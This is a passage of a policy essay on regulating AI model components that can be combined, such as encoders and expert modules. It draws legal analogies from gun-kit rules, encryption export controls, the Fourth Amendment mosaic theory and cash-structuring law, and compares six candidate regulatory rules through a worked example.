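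American gun law offers a domestic comparison. The Gun Control Act of 1968 requires licensed dealers to run background checks and manufacturers to put serial numbers on firearms. Its definition of a firearm includes a weapon that someone can readily convert to fire. In 2022 the federal firearms agency, ATF, issued a rule applying this definition to kits of parts that buyers finish at home. The Supreme Court upheld the rule by seven votes to two in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* in March 2025.

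One kit before the Court, sold as "Buy Build Shoot", contained all the parts of a pistol. A person who had never seen the kit made a working gun from it in 21 minutes with common tools. The Court decided that at least some kits count as firearms, as do some partly finished frames (the frame is the part that houses the firing mechanism). That was enough to defeat a challenge to the rule as a whole, and the Court left harder cases for later.

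To decide whether something can "readily" be assembled, ATF considers, among other things, the time, skill, equipment and expense required, and whether the missing parts are easy to get. These factors would apply well to models, and attaching an encoder would probably meet the test because it takes little time and computing power. A developer who publishes an encoder, a language model and instructions for joining them has in effect published a kit, even if each file is on a separate web page.

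The kit idea is much harder to apply to files from unrelated developers. A gun kit's seller chose its parts, but nobody selects the contents of Hugging Face to make one particular model. The test also becomes very broad if a missing part counts as present because anyone can download it, since almost every language model would then be a kit for a vision-language model.

### Software with an empty slot

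In the 1990s, American officials restricted exports of some software that contained no encryption, because it had an interface where users could add their own. Regulators later called this an "open cryptographic interface", meaning one that lets a customer insert encryption without the manufacturer's help. Microsoft dealt with this by making Windows accept only encryption modules that carried the company's digital signature. It could then export Windows and control which modules users could add.

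MIT removed the encryption functions, and the code that called them, from the export version of Kerberos, a system for logging in securely to a network. Programmers outside the United States put both back.

The government relaxed most of these controls in 2000, by which time strong encryption was widely available abroad. An October 2000 rule (Federal Register, 2000) changed the treatment of open cryptographic interfaces and made it easier to export encryption products to the European Union and eight other countries. A general authorization from the Bureau of Industry and Security now covers many foreign products designed to work with American ones through a cryptographic interface. Their makers must leave the encryption functions unchanged, and the bureau must already have authorized the American encryption inside.

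The old policy treated a product as more dangerous when outsiders could easily complete it, which is also the concern with model components. But people can attach a connector to a language model that wasn't designed with a slot for one, so a rule against open slots would cover every published language model. Microsoft's solution, a signature check, wouldn't work either, because the check is part of the software that runs the model, and people who download the weights can run them with other software.

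### What carries over to model weights

Export controls' practice of listing the most important parts alongside the whole item would work fairly well for AI models. The part to list would be the anchor for FlexOlmo and the language model for a vision-language model. A kit rule could also apply to a single developer who publishes matching components, and the conditions that release parts from export controls show how to exempt ordinary components.

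However, export law mostly doesn't cover published material. The missile annex doesn't control software in the public domain, which here means software that anyone may pass on, even if it is copyrighted. The Bureau of Industry and Security likewise excludes most published software from its rules. The Commerce Department's rescinded control on model weights also made an exception for published weights.

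Encryption source code is a partial exception. The American rules don't cover it in a printed book, but they can cover the same code on a disk. A rule on open-weight releases would have to restrict publication. That could raise a free-speech challenge in the United States, because a federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code. Whether weights have the same protection is unsettled.

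The physical differences between missile parts and model files matter at least as much. A rocket motor can go into only one missile, so a government can allow a limited number for a satellite program. The missile annex permits looser treatment of some subsystems on this basis, if the exporter accepts quantity limits and provides a statement of how the buyer will use them. Neither condition works for a file that anyone can copy, because one download can supply any number of combinations and a public release has no particular buyer to sign a statement.

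Inspectors can trace many physical parts by serial number, but model weights don't have one, and fine-tuning or merging changes the values that might otherwise identify a file. Customs officers can stop a crate at a border, but they have no similar chance to stop someone from downloading an adapter.

Missile parts also need factories, so the regime's strictest rule applies to production facilities, and Category II includes machine tools and large propellant mixers. Even a country that has the drawings for a motor case may struggle to make one. Someone who combines published models, however, needs a few GPUs at most. The closest equivalent to a missile factory is the data center where a developer trains the base model, and governments already try to control the chips inside it.

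## How does the law treat activity split into small pieces?

Export controls mostly classify a part by what it is or what it fits. Other areas of American law deal with acts and records that look harmless individually and matter only in bulk. Courts and lawmakers have handled these with two kinds of rules. Aggregation rules add the pieces together and apply to the total, whatever the reason for the split. Intent rules punish people who split something to stay below a threshold.

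### When many observations become a search

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and police usually need a warrant to conduct a search. Courts traditionally looked at each police action separately, so officers could take any number of steps without a warrant as long as no single step was a search.

The D.C. Circuit's *USA v. Lawrence Maynard* (2010), a federal appeals ruling, departed from this. Police had tracked a suspect named Jones through a GPS device on his Jeep, 24 hours a day for 28 days, without a valid warrant. The government argued that anyone could have watched the Jeep on public roads. The judges replied that a stranger might see one trip but had essentially no chance of seeing a whole month of them. They also thought a month of movements revealed things no single trip could. Someone who sees a woman visit a gynecologist learns little, but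 can guess much more if she goes to a baby supply store a few weeks later.

On the day of the ruling, the law professor Orin Kerr named this the "mosaic theory" in *D.C. Circuit Introduces “Mosaic Theory” Of Fourth Amendment* (The Volokh Conspiracy). The term came from intelligence work, where items of little use by themselves can become valuable once an analyst combines them (Brookings, *The Emerging Law of Detention 2.0*, 2016). The judges pointed out that the government had often used this argument in court to keep trivial-looking information secret.

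The Supreme Court upheld the result in *United States v. Jones* (2012), but its reason was that police had trespassed on the vehicle. Five justices wrote or joined separate opinions agreeing that long-term tracking is a search even without a trespass. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court held that police carry out a search when they obtain seven days of location records from a phone company. It left shorter periods undecided.

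According to Dorf on Law's *The "Mosaic Theory" and the Aftermath of Carpenter* (2020), lower courts widely accept that the amount of data matters, but they have not broadly adopted a stronger version of the mosaic theory, which combines different kinds of records. Joining a vision encoder to a language model resembles the stronger version because the two files do quite different things.

### Kerr's grouping problem

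Kerr doubted from the start that the theory could work. Kerr (2012), in *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment*, objects that nobody can say when a mosaic forms. In *Jones*, Justice Alito wrote that police had "surely" crossed the line before the end of four weeks, but he didn't say where the line was. Kerr also points out that a court has to decide which observations to add together before it can compare the total with any line. He gives examples:

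- A GPS device switches on for one hour a day over 28 days. Is that 28 days of tracking or 28 hours?
- Police track a suspect for five days, give up, and track the same person for three more days a few years later. If the limit is seven days, have they passed it?
- Officers use GPS for six days, phone records for three and their own eyes for one. Is the total ten days or six?
- State police track someone for five days, and federal agents, in a separate investigation, do the same for another five. Do the two periods count together?

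Kerr also asks whether collecting the data is enough to create a mosaic, or whether someone must analyze it too. He expects courts to take years to settle such questions, by which time the technology would be obsolete. He would prefer courts to rule that certain steps are always searches, however little the police learn from them.

Each of these questions has a counterpart for model components. A regulator would have to decide whether to count an adapter released three years ago, whether encoders and expert modules belong in the same total, and whether to add up files from developers who have never met. The question about analysis becomes whether publishing matching parts is enough or someone must first join them.

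The threshold is less of a problem for models, because an assessor can join the components and test the result. Courts have no such test, though *Machine Learning and the Fourth Amendment* (2014) describes an attempt to provide one by using machine learning to find the point at which a mosaic forms. But deciding what to group is harder for models than for police tracking, because there are many possible sets of components.

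### A ruling that stopped counting hours

The Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) concerned a much smaller amount of data. After a bank robbery in Virginia, police obtained a warrant requiring Google to identify phones that had been within 150 meters of the building. Google gave police two hours of location records for some of those phones, which led them to Okello Chatrie. An appeals court panel found that this was not a search because police had seen only an "individual trip viewed in isolation", as quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy.

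The Supreme Court disagreed on 29 June 2026. Justice Kagan, writing for the majority, rejected the idea that constitutional protection begins only once an intrusion goes too far. She also raised some of Kerr's questions. If the limit were six hours, could an officer ask for the records from 6 a.m. to noon, and then for those from 12:30 to 6:30 p.m.? Would state and federal investigators get six hours each? The Court did not have to answer them, because it treated any police access to such phone location records, even for a short period, as a search. It sent the case back to the appeals court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

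The law firm Stevens & Lee's *Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy* suggests that the ruling may end the mosaic theory in practice. That seems right for phone locations but less certain for other records. Justice Alito, dissenting, noted that police can still get bank records without a warrant, even though a person's payments can be just as revealing.

The outcome resembles what Kerr recommended in 2012, but the side he supported did not win. *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae* (Kerr, 2026) supported the government, and Kerr called the opinion "surprising" in Stanford Law School's *Stanford’s Orin Kerr on Court’s Decision Requiring Warrant for Google Location Data*.

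The equivalent for AI models would be to review every component, however small. Reviewers could still approve a component, just as police may still carry out a search if they can justify it. The number of cases makes this difficult. Google received just over 11,000 of these location warrants in 2020, whereas Hugging Face hosts millions of models.

One of the Court's reasons applies better to model components. The police picked only two hours of data, but from a database of nearly everywhere a person had been, and the Court gave weight to the size of that database. A regulator could likewise judge a small file by the model it came from, much as the EU guidelines treat one developer's fine-tuned versions of a model as a single model.

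### Secrets made of unclassified items

Governments also consider information in combination when they decide what to keep secret. Section 1.7(e) of Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals an additional association or relationship that meets the standards for classification and that the individual items do not reveal.

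Suppose a naval base keeps separate lists of food deliveries, crew leave and tugboat bookings. None of them is secret, but someone who has all three can work out when a submarine will sail. Officials could leave the three lists unclassified but classify a file that combines them, if they can explain how disclosing that file would damage national security.

For AI models, this would mean restricting the joined model while leaving its parts unrestricted. This approach works for the navy because the base holds all three lists and can control who sees them together. The order applies only to information that the government owns, produces or controls. If the lists were already on the internet, anyone could combine them, and classifying the navy's own combined file would achieve very little. Restricting a joined model would have the same problem, because anyone can combine its parts as soon as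 their weights are published.

In 1979 the US government sued *The Progressive* to stop the magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, said he had pieced it together from unclassified sources. The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts information about nuclear weapons no matter who produces it, and a judge temporarily blocked publication. The government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information. So even a law that covers people outside the government may not keep compiled information from being published for long if others can compile it too.

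### Checking what is already public

The US open-data policy of May 2013, White House memorandum M-13-13, required agencies to check for dangerous combinations of data, a problem it called the "mosaic effect", before publishing anything. Before releasing potentially sensitive data, an agency had to determine whether combining it with other public data, in any medium and from any source, could identify a person or create a security problem. Congress put a similar instruction into a law on government data that took effect in 2019.

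A case from the 1990s shows why. A Massachusetts agency had given researchers hospital records of state employees, with names removed but birth dates, sexes and ZIP codes left in. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student at MIT, bought the voter list for the city of Cambridge for $20. Six voters had the same birth date as the governor, William Weld. Three of them were men, and only one of those lived in his ZIP code, so she could pick out his medical record by combining the two files, although neither file alone linked him to a diagnosis.

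The 2013 policy is the closest of these rules to a test of marginal contribution, because it required agencies to compare a new release with everything already public, whoever had published it. It also covered accidental combinations, since the agency's motive made no difference. But as with that test, the agency that published second had to hold back its data, even if the first release was more careless.

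The policy also relied on federal agencies to do the checking. Agencies have lawyers and statisticians, and each has a limited number of datasets to release. Even so, the memorandum set no numerical limit and left the judgment to the agency. Few hobbyists who publish adapters could make that kind of judgment.

### The $10,000 line

The American rules on cash combine an aggregation rule with an intent rule. A bank must report to the Treasury any cash transaction of more than $10,000. It must also treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and total more than $10,000 in one business day. The bank totals deposits and withdrawals separately, across all its US branches.

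This rule answers Kerr's grouping questions by defining the group as one person, one bank, one business day and one direction of payment. A bank clerk can apply it without deciding whether a pattern looks suspicious, but anyone who knows the rule can also see what falls outside it. Congress therefore made structuring a crime in 1986. Section 5324 of title 31 of the US Code prohibits splitting up transactions, or helping someone else do so, to evade the reports. The ban applies even if no single day's total exceeds $10,000.

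| One customer's cash deposits | Must the bank report them as a large transaction? | Has the customer committed structuring? |
|---|---|---|
| $12,000 on Monday | Yes | No |
| $6,000 and $5,000 on Monday, at two branches of one bank | Yes, if the bank knows of both | Only if the purpose was to avoid a report |
| $6,000 and $5,000 on Monday, at two different banks | No | Only if the purpose was to avoid a report |
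| $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Tuesday | No | Only if the purpose was to avoid a report |

The last two customers may have done nothing wrong. A shopkeeper might deposit $9,000 a day because the shop earns that much, or because its insurance covers no more cash than that. Besides reporting large cash deposits, banks must also report suspicious patterns, which gives investigators a starting point, but a prosecutor still has to prove that the customer meant to avoid a report.

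The law on what a prosecutor must prove changed in 1994. Waldemar Ratzlaf had brought $100,000 in cash to a Reno casino to pay part of a $160,000 debt. After the casino told him that it would have to report a cash payment over $10,000, he bought cashier's checks from several banks, each for less than $10,000. In *Ratzlaf v. United States*, the Supreme Court overturned his conviction by five votes to four. The law at the time punished only "willful" violations, and the majority read this to require proof that he knew structuring was illegal, not just that he knew about the reports and tried to avoid them.

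Congress removed that requirement later the same year. Prosecutors now have to show that the defendant knew about the reporting rule and meant to evade it, but not that the defendant knew structuring was a crime.

The Internal Revenue Service used the broader offense to seize some small businesses' bank accounts over patterns of deposits, even when the owners had earned the money legally. In 2019 Congress limited the agency's structuring seizures to money that came from an illegal source or that someone had split up to hide another crime. A rule against splitting AI models could also penalize innocent developers, because they often have good reasons to publish small files.

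### Structuring applied to training compute

*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) applies the idea to AI training. It defines compute structuring as splitting or altering computing work to avoid regulation, and proposes that cloud companies, which rent out the necessary hardware, watch for it.

In general terms, they think a cloud company could recognize jobs that might be AI training from the amount and speed of the computation and the traffic between machines. The company could then add up jobs that appear to belong together and refer the customer for inspection if the total passed a legal threshold. Seferis and Fist would accept some false alarms to avoid missing a real case. Their conclusion depends on five assumptions:

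1. Fewer than ten cloud companies can run training on the largest scale.
2. These companies can record basic facts about each job, such as the hardware and the time used, without reading the customer's code or data.
3. They can verify who their customers are.
4. They report large jobs to one another or to a central body.
5. A developer wants to finish a leading model within about 18 months.

The fifth assumption matters because Seferis and Fist don't expect to stop a determined developer completely. They count a delay of three years or more as success, since other developers would have moved ahead by then.

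Most of these assumptions are plausible, but the fourth is the weakest. Cloud companies do only some of this reporting today, and a central body would need cooperation between governments that often disagree. Seferis and Fist argue that the method is "likely feasible", but they did not try it on real cloud data, and they note that the public datasets of cloud jobs don't represent training on the largest scale.

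Despite the name, their method works more like the bank's daily total than like the crime of structuring. It adds up the compute first and leaves any question about the customer's purpose to the inspection.

They conceded that the method could fail if developers can train parts almost independently and combine them afterwards, but considered this unproven for the largest models. FlexOlmo's experts were trained and combined this way, although on a much smaller scale. A regulator would also learn little about the joining itself from cloud monitoring, because joining parts takes so little computing power. If the parts are already public, there may be no large training job left to detect.

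### Applying the rules to model parts

A developer who deliberately splits a model is the AI counterpart of Ratzlaf. An intent rule could cover that developer. Lawmakers could follow Congress by requiring proof that the developer knew about the threshold and meant to evade it, but not that the developer knew splitting was illegal. Training records, internal messages and files that fit together exactly would help prove intent. The files alone would not be enough, because a developer might publish EMO's experts in groups so that people with small computers can run the one they need.

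If an aggregation rule clearly defines which pieces count together, regulators don't have to prove why they were split. Regulators could count everything from one training run as one model, or count together all of a developer's releases within a look-back period. Like the $10,000 rule, either approach would be easy to apply but would leave gaps for an intent rule to fill.

An intent rule could cover developers who knowingly join a plan to evade it, just as the structuring law covers people who help someone else split a deposit. Proving a plan would be harder in a project like FlexOlmo, where contributors need no contact with one another. The coordinator who published the anchor might have meant to evade the rule even though most contributors did not. An aggregation rule could instead treat all the experts made for one anchor as a group. That wouldn't require proof of an agreement, but someone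 would have to collect the experts and test them together.

A rule based on intent can't cover unrelated developers whose parts happen to fit together, or a stranger who later combines those parts. A rule that treats a kit of parts as the finished product would be hard to apply.

Only an aggregation rule could cover this case, and it works only if someone can see all the pieces. A bank sees its own customers' deposits, and the navy holds its own lists. Public weights are in one way easier to observe, because a regulator can download them all. But many files don't identify their base model, and a list of files doesn't show what they can do together. Hugging Face is the closest equivalent to a bank because it sees uploads from many developers, but it can't see files shared elsewhere or what people assemble on their own computers.

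The rule would also have to make someone responsible for the total. That would most obviously be whoever published the last part, though they may have had no way of knowing that it completed anything. Kerr raises a similar problem with the police. If courts can't say in advance when separate steps add up to a search, officers may pass that point without being at fault. The cash rules deal with this by requiring a bank to add up only the transactions it knows about. The same limit would be fair to people who upload components, but it would excuse nearly everyone in the accidental case.

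## What would a rule that judges combinations look like?

Suppose a company publishes a language model in March. Training it took 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under a release limit of 10²⁵, and it scores 57 on a test of dangerous abilities where the limit is 60. With the best public encoder attached, it scores 59. In April a university that has never been in contact with the company publishes a stronger encoder, which took 6 × 10²³ FLOP to train. With this encoder attached, the model scores 63.

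The table compares six rules a government might apply. Its third column refers to the three ways parts accumulate: deliberate splitting, coordination between developers, and accident (as in this example).

| Rule | Who applies it | What it covers | Information needed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge each file alone | Each publisher | None of the three reliably | The file's own compute or scores | Very little |
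| Add inherited compute | Whoever publishes the joined model | All three, but only if someone publishes the result | Training records for every part | Bookkeeping |
| Test with foreseeable partners | The publisher of each new part | All three, if the tester picks the right partners | The public parts and ways to join them | Tests for every release, and refusals for latecomers |
| Control only the general base model | The base model's developer | All three, unless a suitable base is already public | The base model's compute and breadth | Fewer open general models |
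| Regulate the developer | A regulator, for a few large companies | Splitting, and coordination within a corporate group | Spending and internal records | Oversight of those companies |
| Monitor everything public and tighten later releases | A public agency | All three, often too late | All published files and repeated tests | Permanent staff and computing power |

### Compute as a filter, and compute as a sum

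If the rule judges each file alone, both releases are legal. Defenders of compute thresholds have a practical reason to accept some misses like this. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in an AI newsletter, proposes that regulators test every model above a compute threshold for dangerous abilities and restrict only the models that fail. Without the threshold, developers would have to run expensive tests on thousands of models that are very unlikely to be dangerous, which many startups couldn't afford. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by a group of experts for the state's governor, also accepts compute as a cheap first filter, though not as the only test.

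A filter works only if the models it lets through are harmless. The university's encoder used 6% of the compute limit, so it would never reach the testing stage. Transformer's argument is about noticing a new danger when it first appears, probably in the largest models. It explicitly leaves aside what to do once smaller models catch up, which is when a rule on combinations would matter most. Dean Ball made the opposite case in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, published in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. One of his examples was Sakana AI's merged model, which gained ability using very little compute.

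Adding inherited compute brings the pair to 1.01 × 10²⁵, just over the limit. Under a rule like the EU's, that total matters only when someone publishes the joined model, so the university could still release its encoder and others could attach it privately. A stricter law could make the university count the company's model as part of its own release. But because total compute doesn't measure quality, that law would also block an encoder no better than CLIP if training it had used as much compute.

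A sum also needs reliable records. Casper and colleagues propose that developers submit itemized accounts that describe each activity, including whether it relied on open resources, and show the calculation. Even if regulators left public parts out of the total, they would learn from the accounts which parts developers were combining.

### A duty to test with foreseeable partners

A law could instead require anyone who publishes a component to test it with its reasonably foreseeable partners. Publishers would need a workable definition of "foreseeable". A partner could, for example, count as foreseeable if it is public on the day the publisher applies, public software can join it to the new component, and joining them takes less than a set amount of compute. The company's language model would meet all three conditions for the university's encoder, and so would an anchor for an expert module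 made to fit it.

Publishers shouldn't choose the partners. The California report cites an earlier New York AI rule as a warning that many companies may conclude a rule doesn't cover them if they alone decide. A regulator could instead publish a reference set, perhaps the three strongest open models of each kind, and update it every quarter.

Aviation has a version of this duty. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) explains that a US type certificate approves an aircraft's design and all its component parts. The aircraft manufacturer chooses those parts, but an AI regulator would have to guess which model components strangers will combine.

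The tests would be affordable for a company but less so for a university. If the language model has 100 billion weights, training the pair on 50 billion tokens takes about 3 × 10²² operations. At 1.5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second per GPU, that is about 56,000 GPU-hours, or nearly $80,000 at the $1.41 an hour implied by LLaVA-OneVision-1.5's budget. A shorter run like the original LLaVA's would cost much less but might underestimate what the pair can do. The regulator could reasonably pay for the test or run it itself.

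Timing is a bigger problem for the university. The California report points out that developers can estimate compute before they train a model, but can't know its test results until they have built it. A combined score also depends on what other people publish in the meantime. On the same assumptions about price and speed, the university would have spent about $1.6 million on training before it learned that the pair scored 63 and that it couldn't release the encoder.

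### Why should the latecomer pay?

The university can fairly complain that it alone has to withhold its work, even though that work adds only four points and the company's model supplies most of the 63.

American air-pollution law similarly limits large new plants in areas with clean air. Each can use only what remains of a fixed allowed increase in pollution, and earlier plants may have used most of it. However, an old plant can make room by closing or cutting its emissions, while nobody can withdraw the company's weights once they are released.

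One remedy is to require a margin below the limit, to allow for better components in the future. If a language model with the best public encoder had to score at least five points below the limit, the company's score of 59 would fail and the university could publish. Five points may not be enough, since replacing CLIP with a better encoder added 12.5 points on text and documents in the LLaVA-OneVision tests. Tse and colleagues already recommend lower capability thresholds for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because the developer loses control after release. A margin for future components would lower those thresholds further, and would keep some models closed that would never have exceeded the limit with any component.

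Alternatively, the regulator could judge all the releases planned for one quarter together. It would see that the company's model and the university's encoder can't both be released, and could choose the one that benefits the public more. Developers would then have less reason to rush, at least within a quarter, but harmless releases might have to wait up to three months.

In the United States the university might also sue. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* argues that even if the First Amendment protects language models, an approval process gives developers enough legal safeguards. The argument seems more persuasive when the regulator objects to the developer's own model than when it refuses an encoder because of something another organization published.

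### Closing only the base model

A rule on general base models would not cover encoders, adapters or expert modules. If the company had kept its language model closed, the university could have published its encoder without anyone testing the two together. But the company's model is just under the limit, so this rule would allow its release, and the pair would still reach 63. The rule works only if the limit is low enough to account for what people will attach. Requiring unmergeable weights wouldn't help, because people could still connect an encoder.

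Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, support putting the main duties on the original developers, who are few and generally well funded. The people who modify their models range from individuals to large corporations, and there are too many for one set of rules to suit. But Williams and colleagues also point out that no original developer can predict every modification, so they want governments to monitor the people who modify models and impose targeted duties on them where their changes can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

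Among other measures, they suggest that original developers limit what others may change, which is realistic for a hosted model but not for downloaded weights. A developer could instead leave dangerous material out of the training data. Tse and colleagues report that models trained this way resist harmful fine-tuning much better than models patched afterwards, but can still use dangerous information that someone supplies while they run. An expert module trained on the missing material could probably supply that information too.

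Advocates of open models have good reason to object to this rule, since research on combining models depends on access to weights. In the CSET report *The Use of Open Models in Research*, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) examined 258 papers that needed the weights of open language models. They identified eight ways researchers use models, five of which require the weights. Combining models is one of the five, and about 8% of the papers did it.

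Several of their examples are medical. Researchers at Cairo University combined an image model trained on chest X-rays with a language model to help radiologists write reports. Another team merged a general model with one specialized in biology, and after fine-tuning, the merged model roughly matched the closed GPT-3.5 Turbo on medical tests. SkinGPT-4 joins a vision model to an open language model to help diagnose skin diseases.

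Eight percent is only about 20 papers, but the sample probably misses a lot of this work. It covers papers from 2019 to 2024 that named one of eight language model families in the title or abstract, and it favors heavily cited papers. The share is also weak evidence of how valuable the research was.

A rule would prevent more or less of this research depending on where it set the limit. All eight families are general language models, so a strict version of "narrow open, general closed" would have blocked all 258 papers. A limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would have affected few of them, because most of the models had 7 to 70 billion weights. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) likewise argues that smaller, less broadly capable open models can provide many of the benefits of openness.

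Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, suggest as a further protection that open models might be exempt by default. To restrict them, a regulator would have to show that they materially increase a specific risk, that milder measures would not be enough and that the restriction is narrow. Under the same rule for combinations, the regulator would have to build and test the pair before refusing the university's encoder.

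### Regulating the company instead of the model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose basing regulation on the developer. Their sample law covers anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of broadly capable AI. They argue that rules based on a model's properties go out of date too quickly. For example, OpenAI's small o1-mini outperformed many leading models at coding and mathematics, but almost certainly used less compute than the threshold of 10²⁶ operations that American proposals usually set.

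They also point out that companies make new models by fine-tuning and combining old ones, so a law based on models has to define which changes make a model new. Under their approach, a company might have to report periodically any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in anything it trains, stores or deploys. The law would not need to decide whether a combination counted as one model or two.

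In one of Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples, which closely resembles the problem of components, a company has a powerful AI agent that has no secret data about biological weapons and a much weaker model that does. The two together could be dangerous even if neither is alone. A regulator who oversees the whole company can ask about the pair, so this approach is well suited to deliberate splitting. A company might divide its spending among subsidiaries to stay below $1 billion, but Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labor law already have ways to treat related companies as one. They also expect so few companies to be covered that evasion would be obvious.

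In the example, the company might have to report its language model and explain how it tested the model. The university spends far less than $1 billion, so it would publish its encoder without review. FlexOlmo's contributors could be outside the rule for the same reason.

The California report calls developer-level thresholds "generally undesirable", partly because small organizations can build influential models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did. It also warns that such thresholds could cover large companies in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only spending on AI, which largely avoids covering those companies but can still miss small developers of influential models. They concede that if dangerous abilities spread to many models behind the leading ones, they have no very good answer for regulating those models, and they suggest investing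 heavily in protecting critical infrastructure. Their proposal would miss most unrelated developers whose components happen to fit together.

### Watching everything that is public

An agency could instead test public models and components in combination, and tighten the rules for new releases as the best combined score approached the limit. In the example, if the agency tested the company's model in March and found that it scored 59 with a public encoder, it could require a joint test for any stronger encoder. If it waited until May, it would find the score of 63 only after both files were public.

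The agency would need more information than hosting sites can provide. Open-weight models are often modified and redistributed many times in different countries, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out, and nobody can monitor their use centrally. Tse and colleagues suggest using indirect evidence, such as patterns of abuse on similar hosted models and tests of modified versions on public sites.

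Incident reports could add to this. The California report recommends compulsory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users, starting with a narrow list of harms so that minor complaints don't hide serious ones. Reporting can be expensive. The report cites an estimate that compulsory reporting of cyberattacks in the United States would cost billions of dollars over ten years, though the report projects larger benefits.

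Monitoring also creates a problem for people who have already published. A company's language model may be legal in March and part of a prohibited combination in April, after a university releases an encoder, even though the model's weights haven't changed. A fair law would judge each release by what was public when its developer applied, and wouldn't penalize the company for the later encoder. The agency could freeze the list of components it considers alongside the model for 90 days after an application, so that new releases didn't change the result during the review.

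Future publishers also need some certainty about how the rules may change. Arnold and Bernardo recommend fixed review dates, advance notice and a clause that states the law's purpose and limits how far an agency can extend it. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, agencies can update regulations more easily than legislatures can amend statutes, but courts can strike down a regulation on grounds that wouldn't apply to a statute.

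If the agency found the 63 only after both files were public, asking websites to remove the files would stop only casual users. Tse and colleagues accept that the response would then have to come from the wider community of hosts, users and defenders.

The best time to act is therefore before the last part comes out. The university could give its encoder to selected defenders, such as the people who maintain important software, and delay the public release. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models this kind of head start. It succeeds if the defenders put protections in place before adversaries obtain an equivalent model elsewhere and before the public release. Suppose defenders need 1/μ years on average, adversaries need 1/λ years, both times follow exponential distributions, and the delay lasts τ years. The probability of success is then

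[μ / (μ + λ)] × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

Commey's baseline for sophisticated adversaries is λ = 0.95, or just over a year on average. If defenders need three months on average (μ = 4) and the university waits six months, the probability is about 74%. These rates are assumptions rather than measurements. A real estimate would also depend on whether the selected defenders protect enough of the systems at risk.

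### Developers abroad

The university might be in a country that has none of these rules. Restricting a model delays only people who can't get an equivalent one elsewhere, and Commey calculates that this may not favor defenders. After t years of restriction, the share of a group that still has no substitute is e^(−λt). With his baseline rates, 39% of sophisticated adversaries and 50% of defenders (λ = 0.70) still have no substitute after one year. Releasing the model then would help a larger share of defenders than of sophisticated adversaries, although it would also help opportunistic criminals, who rarely have another source.

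Each of the four release policies Commey compares comes out best under some assumptions, and he doesn't conclude that release is better. His model treats each group's search for a substitute as independent. But a foreign developer who published an equally good encoder would end the delay for everyone at once, so the model may overstate how much one country gains by restricting a part that others can easily make.

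*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests influencing developers abroad by selling the latest AI chips only to those who accept oversight. This could work for the largest base models, since their developers need enormous numbers of scarce chips. It would work less well for encoders. Under the earlier assumptions about speed, 1,000 older GPUs could train the university's encoder in about 46 days.
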